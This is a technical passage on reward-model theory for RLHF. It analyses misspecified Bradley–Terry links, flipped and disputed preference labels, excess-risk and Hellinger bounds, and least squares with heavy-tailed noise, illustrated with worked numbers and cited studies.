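Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* which error distributions lead to which link functions. If the two errors are independent Gumbel variables with the same scale, their difference has a logistic distribution, and F is the Bradley–Terry curve. Gaussian errors give Thurstone's 1927 model. Logistic noise is subexponential but not sub-Gaussian, so the standard Bradley–Terry model already assumes latent noise with heavier tails than a normal distribution.

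Cauchy noise has far heavier tails and no finite mean. If W is standard Cauchy, then F(u) = 1/2 + arctan(u)/π. A true difference of 10 gives a choice probability of 0.968, which a Bradley–Terry fit converts to a difference of ln(0.968/0.032), or about 3.4. The table gives the probability that an annotator picks the worse response and the difference that a Bradley–Terry fit would compute from it.

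| True difference | Worse response, logistic | Worse response, Gaussian | Worse response, Cauchy | Inferred difference, Gaussian | Inferred difference, Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.0013 | 0.10 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.063 | 15.1 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.032 | 53.2 | 3.4 |

With Cauchy noise, the inferred difference grows like ln(πu), where u is the true difference, so a true difference of 100 is inferred as 5.7. Gaussian noise instead stretches large differences. Rescaling the rewards can make two curves of inferred against true difference match at one point, but not everywhere.

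### The best wrong reward function

When the link is wrong, ERM still converges to the best function in the class, but even that function's predictions can be inaccurate. For example, if three responses have true rewards 0, 10 and 20 and the noise is Cauchy, the log-odds are 3.4 for each neighbouring pair and 4.1 for the outer pair. No Bradley–Terry rewards can match all three, because the outer difference must be the sum of the other two. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the best fit puts neighbours 3.05 apart. It predicts that the better response wins 95.5% of the time in neighbouring pairs, where the true probability is 96.8%, and 99.8% of the time in the outer pair, where it is 98.4%. *Mind the Gap* (2026) proves consistency guarantees that allow for a wrong Bradley–Terry model, but they contain additional terms for this kind of approximation error.

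The fitted rewards can even rank two responses in the wrong order. Suppose response A has reward 10, and annotators compare it only with a baseline response of reward 0. Response B has reward 9, and a chain of comparisons links it to the same baseline through responses with rewards 3 and 6. With Cauchy noise, the fit puts A 3.4 above the baseline. It puts B 6.5 above the baseline, because each of the three steps in the chain adds 2.17. The fitted rewards match every choice probability in the data exactly, so the excess risk is zero, yet they rank B above A. The excess-risk guarantee does not cover the comparison between A and B, because that pair never occurs in the data.

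This reversal cannot happen if all pairs are equally common and the fit can give each response any reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley–Terry fit then ranks responses by *Borda count*, their average chance of beating another response. If the errors are independent and identically distributed across responses, this ranking agrees with expected utility. Cauchy errors have no expectation, but the ranking still agrees with the underlying rewards, because a response with a higher reward wins more often on average. Real data are much sparser, and Sun and colleagues point out that reward-model datasets typically compare each response only once.

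Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model needs only to preserve order, because any increasing transformation of the reward selects the same best response from a list. That is true for selection, but training with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the reward differences. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/τ) and then normalises. If τ = 1 and two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, a reward difference of 10 makes the better one about 22,000 times as likely as the other, while a difference of 3.4 makes it only about 30 times as likely.

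If developers know the right link, they may be able to use it to fit the reward model by maximum likelihood. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) prove in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that this works when the link's logarithm is strongly concave over the range of reward differences. The logistic and Gaussian links meet this condition on any bounded range. The logarithm of the Cauchy link is concave only above about −0.43, so the condition fails once differences exceed 0.43 in absolute value. The labels are still bounded, but the fitting problem may no longer be convex.

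Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) use the same condition in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, which studies rewards inferred from demonstrations. They construct cases where a tiny error in the model of human behaviour produces a large error in the reward. Under strong log-concavity, however, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most a constant times the KL divergence between the true and assumed behaviour, though this bound does not cover Cauchy choices.

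Another option is to learn the noise distribution along with the preferences. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) tests a learner that fits a mixture of three Gaussians when the true noise is logistic. This mixture still has Gaussian tails, so it could approximate a Cauchy link only over a limited range.

A preference model can also have the right noise distribution but be wrong about what people judge. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) keeps the logistic link but replaces a behaviour's total reward with its *regret*, which measures how far it falls short of optimal decisions. In the paper's example, two short paths each lose 2 points, but only one consists of optimal moves. A model based on total reward predicts indifference, while the regret model predicts a preference for the optimal path.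 The regret model also predicted human choices better in the paper's grid-world experiment.

### Flipped labels

Annotators also misread, get distracted or press the wrong button. If each label flips with probability ρ, a choice probability of p becomes ρ + (1 − 2ρ)p. With 10% flips, the observed probability can't exceed 90%, so a fitted reward difference that matches it can't exceed ln 9, about 2.2. Small differences are multiplied by about 1 − 2ρ, which is 0.8 here. Uniform flips at a rate below 50% don't change which response in each pair is more popular.

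Flips that depend on the input can do more harm. If annotators miss a subtle factual error most of the time, the observed majority favours the wrong response, and more data make the mistake more certain. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models such flips as a second stage after a Bradley–Terry choice, with a flip probability that depends on the pair's content.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, derive the bias that label flips cause in binary feedback on single responses. The expected loss on noisy labels equals the clean loss plus the flip probability times the extra loss from a wrong label. For the logistic loss, that extra loss is y*f, the correct label y* times the model's score f, so flips penalise correct predictions in proportion to their confidence. They tested a correction on three public datasets, using artificial flips whose probability varied with the input, and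 kept 5% of the training labels clean to estimate the flip rates. The table gives R², the share of variance in the clean test labels that each model explained.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Correction with a single flip rate | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Correction with input-dependent rates | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

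A model with a negative R² predicts worse than one that always predicts the mean. Most of the improvement required knowing where the flips were, not just how many.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot responses, and trained Bradley–Terry reward models on them. The average reward margin between chosen and rejected responses halved at 16.3% flips for a model with 86 million parameters and at 32.6% for one with 2 billion. The factor 1 − 2ρ predicts halving at 25% for small differences and earlier for large ones. The larger model's margin therefore shrank less than that of a perfect fit to the noisy population would have. Accuracy barely reflected the loss of margin, and at 10% flips the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

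Which labels were flipped mattered more than how many. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, 40% of the smaller model's preferences reversed, close to the 44% from flipping half of all labels at random. Flipping the 30% with the largest margins reversed only 23%.

Results from robot simulations are less consistent. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, flipped 10% to 40% of a scripted teacher's labels and trained with an algorithm designed to filter out uniform noise. On a running task with 30% flips, the average return was 473 when the flips were uniform and 182 when they fell on the pairs that the reward model scored closest together. On a walking task the order was reversed, with 363 for uniform flips and 498 for flips on the closest pairs. Each figure is an average of only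 five runs, which varied widely.

Noise percentages are not always comparable between experiments. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that corrupting 50% of labels lowered average accuracy on RewardBench, a test set for reward models, only from 84.3% to 75.7%. The corrupted labels were replaced with random ones, many of which favor the correct response by chance. Flipping 50% of binary labels, as Wu did, removes all the information in them.

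### Disagreement between annotators

Annotators often disagree about preferences. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labelled each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on a sample of 300 prompts where annotators could also declare a tie. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four possible answers. They all agreed on 39.2% of items, compared with 6.25% under random guessing, and gave three different answers on 8.3%, compared with 37.5% under random guessing. Wu's participants matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time.

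None of these rates is evidence of heavy tails. If two annotators independently choose the higher-reward response with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so if every pair were equally hard, 71.4% agreement would mean p = 0.83. A logistic link gives that probability at a reward difference of 1.6, a Gaussian link at 0.94 and a Cauchy link at 1.7, so the link cannot be inferred from the agreement rate.

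A reward model's accuracy can exceed 71.4%, although the paper on research reports treats that figure as a practical ceiling. In the same case, where all comparisons are equally hard, a model that always chose the more popular response would match a single expert 83% of the time.

Disagreement is not necessarily error either. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used software to flag suspicious labels in five public datasets. The software flagged between 1.4% and 47.8% of the labels in each dataset, including 39% in HH-RLHF. Such software cannot reliably distinguish mistakes from close calls, and close calls alone can produce many labels that contradict the true order. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from a Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them contradicted the true order. Because the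 link function was correct, these labels added variance but no bias. The scaling trend found with noiseless labels persisted, with a slightly looser fit.

Bias does arise when annotators want different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Suppose 80% of students are 1 unit better off without information about a grant for low-income students, and the other 20% are 10 units better off with it. The information is worth 1.2 units on average. If each student chooses the response that is better for them, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the information a score of ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, without knowing who gave each label, no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

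They also measured the effect on HH-RLHF, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A model trained only on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful response in 3.7% of cases, and one trained only on helpfulness labels did so in 52.4%. A model trained on both kinds of label, without distinguishing them, did so in 25.1%.

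### Where unbounded quantities enter

Every finite dataset has a largest value, so the practical question is whether a limit exists before anyone collects the data.

| Location | Example | Bounded in actual datasets? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary label | Which of two responses is better | Yes, always | Light-tailed noise; a wrong link or systematic flips cause bias |
| Numerical feedback | Ratings and judge scores | Yes, on a fixed scale | Light-tailed noise, possibly with a large scale |
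| Numerical feedback | Response times | Only if the interface sets a time limit | One extreme value can dominate a squared loss |
| Input features | A language model's final hidden state | Usually, if the model normalises it | A long feature vector gives one comparison more influence |
| Reward difference | The gap between two fitted scores | Not unless training limits the weights or scores | Losses can be large, and near-certain choices reveal little about the size of the gap |
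| Error on an optimised policy's outputs | Responses selected for a high score | Unknown, since the original comparisons need not include such responses | A small average error on the data may coexist with large errors after training |

The architecture often bounds the features. LLaMA 7B rescales its final hidden state so that, before learned multipliers, its 4,096 entries have a root mean square of 1. The vector then has length 64, so the difference between two such vectors has length at most 128. Sun and colleagues assume in their theory that features are bounded, with every entry scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

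Bounded labels offer no such protection for the outputs of an optimised policy. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to select the highest-scoring response from increasingly large subsets. For the model trained with 50% flips, the top score kept rising as the subsets grew, but the reward model trained on unflipped labels rated the selected responses no better than random picks.

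## Does the bound hold when reward differences are unbounded?

The slow-rate bound holds for unbounded reward differences as long as they have light tails. The chaining theorem requires nothing stronger because the logistic loss never changes faster than the reward difference. The theorem's constant grows in proportion to the scale of the differences. The fast-rate bound is less secure because its constant grows exponentially with the range of the differences. Balázs and colleagues derive the fast rate from the curvature of the loss, and the logistic loss has almost no curvature where annotators are almost certain.

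Part of that exponential comes from the method of proof. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, a short argument bounds the error in preference probabilities without any tail condition. Large reward differences still cause problems when those probabilities are converted back into rewards.

### The slow rate

The derivative of ln(1 + exp(−yu)) with respect to u is −yσ(−yu), which lies between −1 and 1. The loss difference therefore satisfies |D(f, f*)| ≤ |Δ|, where Δ = f(z) − f*(z), so M₁ = 1 and q₁ = ∞ in Lemma 3 of Balázs and colleagues. The only remaining tail condition is that Δ has an Orlicz norm of order 1 or higher that is at most M₂. Sub-Gaussian and subexponential differences both satisfy this condition. The excess risk is then of order M₂√(H/n), up to logarithmic factors.

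For linear rewards with d well-behaved features, weights of length at most B and n comparisons, the bound is roughly B√(d/n). *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada, 2026) gives the same expression as the standard consequence of the Lipschitz property. With 100 features and 100,000 comparisons, the bound before constants is 0.06 for B = 2, 0.16 for B = 5 and 0.32 for B = 10. A model that predicts 50% for every pair has a loss of 0.693, so a bound above 0.693 would be useless.

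### Curvature and the fast rate

The second derivative of the logistic loss is σ′(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)). It equals 1/4 at u = 0 and shrinks like exp(−|u|). If every reward difference lies between −b and b, the loss is strongly convex with m = σ′(b), and the Bernstein constant 4/m becomes

4/σ′(b) = 4(e^b + 2 + e^(−b)).

The last column of the table gives the sample size at which the fast-rate term, (4/σ′(b)) · d/n, drops below the slow-rate term, b√(d/n). It assumes 100 features and ignores constants and logarithms.

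| Limit b | Preference probability at b | Curvature σ′(b) | Bernstein constant | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 38 | 36,000 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 600 | 1.4 million |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 88,000 | 7.8 billion |

Without any limit on the differences, the constant is infinite.

The cross-entropy example of Balázs and colleagues, with predicted probabilities between λ and 1 − λ, has the same problem even though its Bernstein constant C is always below 4. In Lemma 3, θ grows with M₁²C, and M₁ is 1/λ in that example, so the product is 4((1 − λ)/λ)². A probability of 1 − λ corresponds to a reward difference b with e^b = (1 − λ)/λ, so the product equals 4e^(2b), which is about 39,000 for λ = 0.01. The same model written in rewards has M₁ = 1 and a product of about 404. Working with probabilities moves the exponential from C to M₁ and roughly squares it in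 the product.

### A lower bound built on confident mistakes

A better proof could not remove the exponential in general, as Hazan, Koren and Levy (2014) showed in *Logistic Regression*. They considered feature vectors of length at most 1 and weight vectors of length at most B. For any algorithm that outputs such a weight vector, they constructed a distribution on which its expected excess risk is at least of order √(B/n), provided there are at least two features and n is at most of order e^B. In this regime, no such algorithm can guarantee an expected excess risk of at most a polynomial in B divided by n. With a single feature, the best possible rate in n is n^(−2/3).

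Chardon and colleagues quote a stronger version, BR/√n, for features of length at most R and n up to exp(cBR). The theorem that Hazan and colleagues prove, however, gives √(BR/n) after rescaling.

The construction has three kinds of comparison. The common kind has a tiny feature vector, and its labels push the second weight up. The two rare kinds together make up at most 1/B of the data. Their labels push the second weight down, and they differ only in the sign of the first feature. The best compromise is a second weight of about 0.9B, where the model gets every rare comparison wrong by a reward difference of about 0.64B. The loss is almost linear for such confident mistakes, so it barely constrains the first weight. A slight imbalance ε between the two rare kinds therefore moves the best first weight a long way, and detecting the imbalance takes on the order of B/ε² comparisons.

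Under a correct Bradley–Terry model, a label that contradicts a reward difference of 0.64B has probability of about exp(−0.64B). In the construction, every rare comparison receives such a label. The lower bound therefore applies to models that are badly wrong about some pairs, and it does not rule out better rates when the model is correct.

### When does a maximum-likelihood fit exist?

If nothing limits the weights, ERM may have no solution. This happens when the data are *linearly separated*, meaning that some weight vector ranks every labelled pair the way the annotator did. Each doubling of that vector doubles every fitted difference and lowers every loss, so the average loss approaches zero without reaching a minimum. Chardon and colleagues explain that if the feature differences span the whole space, a maximum-likelihood fit exists exactly when no nonzero weight vector agrees with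 every label, counting ties as agreement.

Separation is likely when there are many features, because more directions could then separate the data. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, any set of fewer than 4,096 comparisons has a separating vector. Separation is also likely when the signal is strong, because almost all labels then agree with the true rewards. Penalizing or limiting the weights restores a solution, but on separated data the size of the fitted rewards then depends on the penalty or limit.

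Chardon and colleagues determine how these two effects combine in an idealised case. The entries of the feature difference are independent standard normal variables, the Bradley–Terry model is correct, and the signal strength B is the length of the true weight vector, or e if that is larger. True reward differences are then normal with a standard deviation of about B, so they are unbounded. If

n ≥ c₁B(d + ln(1/κ)),

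then with probability at least 1 − κ the fit exists and its excess risk is at most c₂(d + ln(1/κ))/n. The constants are universal. Below a threshold of the same form with a smaller constant, the fit fails to exist with probability at least κ, for d ≥ 70 and κ ≤ 1/e. Far below Bd comparisons, the chance that a fit exists is exponentially small in √d or smaller. For n well above both B and d but well below Bd, the true weight vector typically does not separate the data, but some other vector does.

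Signal strength thus affects how many comparisons are needed for the fit to exist, but once it exists, signal strength does not affect the bound on excess risk. Classical theory for a fixed model and growing n gives an average excess risk of d/(2n), or 0.0005 for 100 features and 100,000 comparisons, so the rate cannot improve. The best earlier guarantee that Chardon and colleagues cite for Gaussian features and the logistic model had an extra factor of B³ and required n to grow like B⁸.

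The exponential factor disappears because the fit depends on the average curvature over all pairs, while strong convexity uses the smallest curvature in the range. Pairs with small reward differences are common enough to keep the average much higher than the minimum. With B = 10, about 8% of pairs have a true difference below 1 in absolute value, and the average curvature is 0.039, compared with 0.000045 at a difference of 10.

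### Direction and length

That average of 0.039 applies when the weight vector changes direction. When only its length changes, the curvature is about 0.0012, because the pairs most affected by a change of scale are those whose labels are nearly certain. Chardon and colleagues find that the error in direction is of order √(d/(Bn)), while the error in length is at most of order √(B³d/n). A stronger signal, meaning a larger B, therefore makes the ranking easier to learn but the scale harder. For B = 10, d = 100 features and n = 100,000 comparisons, the two expressions equal 0.01 and 1.

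*Minimax Optimal Estimator and Improved Error Rate for the MLE* (Chen and Mazumdar, 2026) sharpened the second figure. No method can estimate the length with error below order √(B³/n), even given the direction. Maximum likelihood achieves an error of √(B³/n) + B²d/n, up to logarithmic factors, which is 0.1 + 0.1 in the example. For the whole weight vector, the best possible rate is √(Bd/n) + √(B³/n).

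They conjecture that the additional B²d/n is a real bias of maximum likelihood, which tends to make the weight vector too long. They support this with simulations and a formula for the limit in which d and n grow together. To leading order in d/n, the formula gives an overestimate of the length of about 0.5 for B = 5, 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, which would make every fitted reward difference about 10% too large. Chen and Mazumdar remove the bias by estimating direction and length on separate parts of the data and then applying a correction. Their method attains the best possible rate.

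### Light tails are not enough

Features with light tails do not always behave like Gaussian ones. Chardon and colleagues give an example in which every feature is an independent random sign, +1 or −1, and the true weight vector puts all its weight B on the first feature. These features are bounded, so their tails are as light as possible. But every true reward difference is B or −B, and a label contradicts it with probability below e^(−B). If the sample has n ≤ 0.1e^B comparisons, then with probability at least 90% no label contradicts the true reward difference, so the true weight vector separates the data. For B = 14, this holds for any sample of up to 120,000 comparisons.

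A preference dataset could come close to this. Suppose each pair contains one safe and one harmful response, and annotators care only about safety. The comparisons would show clearly that safety matters but give almost no information about how much.

If the features stay the same but the true weight B is spread evenly over all d of them, each reward difference is a sum of many small terms and is close to normal. The fit then behaves as it does with Gaussian features until B reaches order √d. Beyond that, an exponential requirement returns, with exp(B/√d) in place of e^B for odd d. The distribution of the reward difference near zero therefore matters, as well as the tails of the features.

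Chardon and colleagues turn this into a *two-dimensional margin condition*. Scale the features so that the feature difference x has mean square 1 in every direction, and let η* be the true weight vector. For every unit vector v at right angles to η*, the condition requires

P(|η*·x| ≤ c and |v·x| ≥ 1/c) ≥ 1/(cB),

with a similar requirement for other directions. At least a share of order 1/B of the pairs must be close calls, and the features must vary within those pairs in every direction other than that of η*. A dataset that always pairs a strong model's response with a weak model's may have too few close calls. Another dataset may have plenty, but only between near-duplicates whose features barely differ. It would fail too.

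They also assume subexponential features and an upper limit on the share of close calls. Under these conditions, the Gaussian results hold with an extra factor of ln⁴(B) in both the required sample size and the excess risk. For B = 10, that factor is 28, while e^B is 22,000. Given the other two assumptions, the margin condition is also necessary, up to logarithmic factors, for maximum likelihood to match its Gaussian accuracy in large samples. All log-concave distributions satisfy it with universal constants, whatever the true weights.

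The result also holds when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, with η* now the best weight vector even though none is correct. The term ln(1/κ) grows to B ln(1/κ), and Chardon and colleagues show that this increase is unavoidable even with Gaussian features. The increase is usually harmless. At 95% confidence and B = 10, the term is 30, while the dimension term is 100 for a model with 100 features. The construction of Hazan and colleagues does not contradict the result, because it violates the margin condition. Its close calls all have the same feature vector, whose first entry is zero, so they contain no information about the first weight.

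### A bound that needs no tail condition

Suppose now that the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the class contains the true reward difference, so that f* is the truth. Let p_f(y) = σ(y f(z)) be the probability that f gives to label y, and let p*(y) be the true probability. The logistic loss is −ln p_f(y), so exp(−D(f, f*)/2) is the square root of p_f(y)/p*(y). Taking the expectation over inputs and labels gives

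E[exp(−D(f, f*)/2)] = E[Σ √(p_f(y) p*(y))] = 1 − h²(f),

where the sum runs over the two labels. The quantity h²(f) is the *squared Hellinger distance* between the predicted and true preferences. It is 0 if they agree everywhere and never exceeds 1.

For n independent comparisons, the expectation of a product is the product of the expectations. The exponential of minus half the summed loss differences therefore has mean (1 − h²(f))^n, which is at most exp(−n h²(f)). By Markov's inequality, this is also a limit on the probability that f fits the sample at least as well as the truth does. Over a class of N functions, the union bound then shows that with probability at least 1 − κ, no function with h²(f) above ln(N/κ)/n fits as well as the truth. ERM always picks a function that does, so

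h²(f_n) ≤ ln(N/κ)/n.

The proof does not assume any limit on the rewards, the features or their tails. It works because the ratio p_f(y)/p*(y) has mean 1 under the true model, however extreme the ratio's values are. The proof does not depend on the logistic link either, so maximum likelihood with the Cauchy link satisfies the same bound when that link is correct.

The mean squared error in preference probabilities is at most 2h²(f). With a million candidate functions, 100,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, the root mean square error is at most 0.018.

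A continuous class needs a cover first. With 100 features, weights of length at most 1 and feature differences of length at most 10, a cover of radius 1/n has an entropy of at most 1,261, as in the earlier worked example. Moving from the fitted function to the nearest centre changes the summed loss by at most 10. The bound becomes h² ≤ 0.0127, so the root mean square error is at most 0.16. Allowing weights ten times as long raises this only to 0.17, because the bound depends on the maximum weight length only through a logarithm. If the feature differences have no maximum length, the bound can use their average length instead, provided it is finite.

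The argument is closely related to condition C5. With r = 0, C5 reads E[exp(−D(f, f*)/θ)] ≤ 1, which a correct model satisfies with equality at θ = 1. Balázs and colleagues note that C5 with r = r_0 = 0 is equivalent to a known condition called stochastic mixability. Grünwald and Mehta (2016), in *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions*, study it as the *strong central condition*. The chaining theorem cannot use r = 0, because its bound contains 1/r. The Hellinger argument gets round this by putting 2h²(f) where C5 has r · L(f). With θ = 2,

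E[exp((2h²(f) − D(f, f*))/2)] ≤ 1

holds for every f, because 1 − h² is at most exp(−h²).

Density estimation has long used bounds of this kind. *Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015) proves that the central condition gives a 1/n excess-risk rate for finite classes with bounded losses. It also notes that the known fast rates for unbounded log loss hold only in a weaker sense. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) uses a bound on squared probability errors that also grows with ln(N/κ) and has no exponential factor.

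If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, p_f(y)/p_f*(y) can have a mean above 1, and the argument no longer holds. Grünwald and Mehta point out that the central condition still holds if the set of predicted distributions is convex. For Bradley–Terry classes this set is usually not convex, because the average of two logistic curves is generally not a logistic curve.

### From Hellinger distance to excess risk

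A small Hellinger distance does not guarantee a small excess risk. Grünwald and Mehta give the example of a fair coin, which carries over to preferences. Suppose five annotators compare two equally good responses. With probability 1/16 all five choose the same one, and maximum likelihood then gives the other no chance of winning. The excess risk is infinite, because the next annotator may well choose the other response. More annotators make this less likely but never impossible, so the expected excess risk is infinite at every sample size n, even though the expected squared Hellinger distance shrinks like 1/n.

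To exclude such cases, they introduce a *witness condition*. For some level a and share s, it requires

E[D(f, f*) · 1{D(f, f*) ≤ a}] ≥ s · L(f),

where the indicator 1{…} is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A function's excess risk must not come almost entirely from rare, enormous losses that the sample would probably miss. For a correct model, their Lemma 16 then gives

L(f) ≤ (2/s)(2 + a) · h²(f).

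If reward differences stay between −b and b, then D(f, f*) is at most ln(1 + e^b), which is close to b for large b, so the condition holds with a = ln(1 + e^b) and s = 1. The factor in front of h² is 8.3 for b = 2, 14 for b = 5 and 24 for b = 10, compared with Bernstein constants of 38, 600 and 88,000. For a correct Bradley–Terry model, the constant in the fast rate therefore grows only linearly with the range. In the example with 100 features, where differences can reach 10, the bound on the excess risk is 0.30. This is far above the 0.0005 that classical theory predicts, but below 0.693, the value that would make the bound worthless.

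The framework also covers unbounded reward differences. If they are subexponential with scale M₂, a level a of order M₂ ln n is high enough, and the fast rate worsens only by a logarithmic factor.

Heavier tails cost more. Suppose we know only that E[Δ²] is at most V for every function in the class. Since D(f, f*) is at most |Δ|, losses above a level a contribute at most V/a to the excess risk. Setting a = 2V/L(f) makes this at most half of L(f), so the witness condition holds with s = 1/2. Substituting into the lemma and solving for L(f) gives

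L(f) ≤ 8h²(f) + √(8V) · h(f).

When h² is of order H/n, the second term is of order √(VH/n). Finite variance is therefore enough for the slow rate if the model is correct, whereas Lemma 3 of Balázs and colleagues requires exponential moments for the same rate.

### From probabilities to rewards

The exponential reappears when we convert probabilities back into rewards. The table shows how far a fitted reward difference can be from the true difference if the fitted probability is off by 0.005.

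| True difference | True probability | Error if the probability is 0.005 too high | Error if it is 0.005 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 99.8% | No limit | 1.1 |

When the true reward difference is above about 5.3, the preference probability is within 0.005 of 1, so an error of 0.005 in that probability is compatible with any larger reward difference.

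Converting directly from the Hellinger distance is somewhat better, because it is more sensitive to errors near certainty. A small reward error e at a true difference u adds about σ′(u)e²/8 to the squared distance h². Converting h² back to e² therefore requires multiplying by 8/σ′(u), which is about 1,200 at a difference of 5 and 176,000 at 10. Published guarantees can be much looser. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) converts Hellinger error into reward error with a constant of 16 · exp(4R_max) · R_max², where R_max is the bound on the rewards. For R_max = 5, this is about 2 × 10¹¹. The paper's corresponding constant for numerical ratings grows only quadratically with the range.

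These conversions treat each pair on its own, but a reward model can also infer a large difference from several small ones. If responses with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 connect two responses with rewards 0 and 5, a probability error of 0.005 at each of the five steps adds up to a reward error of at most about 0.13, compared with 1.4 for the direct comparison. Linear models do something similar when they learn weights from pairs with small reward differences and apply them to pairs with large ones, and some algorithms choose their comparisons to avoid the exponential factor. If the data contain no pairs with small differences to connect the two responses, the comparisons can show which one people prefer but not by how much.

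## What happens when feedback is a number with heavy-tailed noise?

A reward model fitted by least squares to unbounded scores usually still converges when the noise is heavy-tailed, but it may converge more slowly than with Gaussian noise, and large errors become much more likely. The chaining theorem of Balázs and colleagues does not cover this case because one of its conditions fails. The problem arises when developers fit a model to a quantity with no fixed range, such as the time a user spends reading a response. Binary labels avoid it because they are bounded.

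### The condition that fails

Let z now stand for a prompt with a single response, and let its score be

Y = f*(z) + ξ,

where f*(z) is the mean score for z and ξ is noise with mean zero. With the squared loss and Δ = f(z) − f*(z), the loss difference is

D(f, f*) = Δ² − 2ξΔ.

Its mean is E[Δ²], so the excess risk is the square of the L2 distance between f and f*.

If ξ has no exponential moment, C4 fails because the fluctuations of D contain 2ξΔ, which has no finite Orlicz norm of order 1 or 2. C5 also fails, and although Balázs and colleagues state a version of their theorem without C4, they state none without C5. C5 limits the mean of an exponential whose exponent now contains 2ξΔ/θ. If the noise is independent of the input and heavy-tailed in both directions, this mean is infinite for every θ and every f that differs from f*. Reading times have a heavy tail only on the right, but the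 mean is still infinite for any function that sometimes predicts too long a time. C3 still holds because it requires only a finite mean.

The product of two light-tailed variables can also be heavy-tailed. *Moving Beyond Sub-Gaussianity in High-Dimensional Statistics* (Kuchibhotla and Chakrabortty, 2018) proves that the product of two variables with sub-Weibull orders a and b has order θ, where 1/θ = 1/a + 1/b. With subexponential noise and sub-Gaussian predictions, ξΔ has order 2/3, which allows tails heavier than exponential. Lemma 3 of Balázs and colleagues excludes this combination.

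### How fast does least squares converge?

A failed condition shows only that one proof does not work. Han and Wellner (2018), in *Convergence Rates of Least Squares Regression Estimators with Heavy-Tailed Errors*, worked out what happens to the fit itself. Least squares fits the sample at least as well as f* does, and rearranging that fact gives

(1/n) Σ Δᵢ² ≤ (2/n) Σ ξᵢΔᵢ.

The fit can therefore be far from f* only if some function in the class correlates strongly with the noise. To bound that correlation, Han and Wellner sort the noise values by size. About n · P(|ξ| > t) of them exceed a level t, and a sum of function values with random signs over that many inputs bounds their contribution. Adding these bounds over all levels bounds the whole right-hand side.

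They assume that the noise is independent of the inputs and has slightly more than p finite moments. The class must contain f*, be uniformly bounded and have entropy of order at most ε^(−α), with α between 0 and 2. The L2 distance between the fit and f* is then at most of order

max{n^(−1/(2+α)), n^(−1/2 + 1/(2p))}.

Least squares achieves the first rate, which is the rate for Gaussian noise, whenever p ≥ 1 + 2/α. The noise values may depend on one another, as long as they are independent of the inputs and every function in the class has mean zero.

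Functions on an interval with a fixed limit on their slope have α = 1. For these functions, noise with three finite moments gives an L2 distance of order n^(−1/3), the same as Gaussian noise, while noise with only two gives n^(−1/4). The excess risks are the squares of these distances, of order n^(−2/3) and n^(−1/2). With only two moments, we could therefore need 4.6 million scores to match the excess risk that Gaussian noise gives with 100,000. The table gives the excess-risk rates for n = 100,000, ignoring constants.

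| Entropy exponent α | Moments needed for the Gaussian rate | Two moments | Three moments | Five moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 5 | 0.0032 | 0.00046 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.0032 | 0.00046 | 0.00046 |
| 3/2 | 2.33 | 0.0032 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |

Smaller classes need more moments to match their Gaussian rate because that rate is faster. With two moments, the bound is the same for every α.

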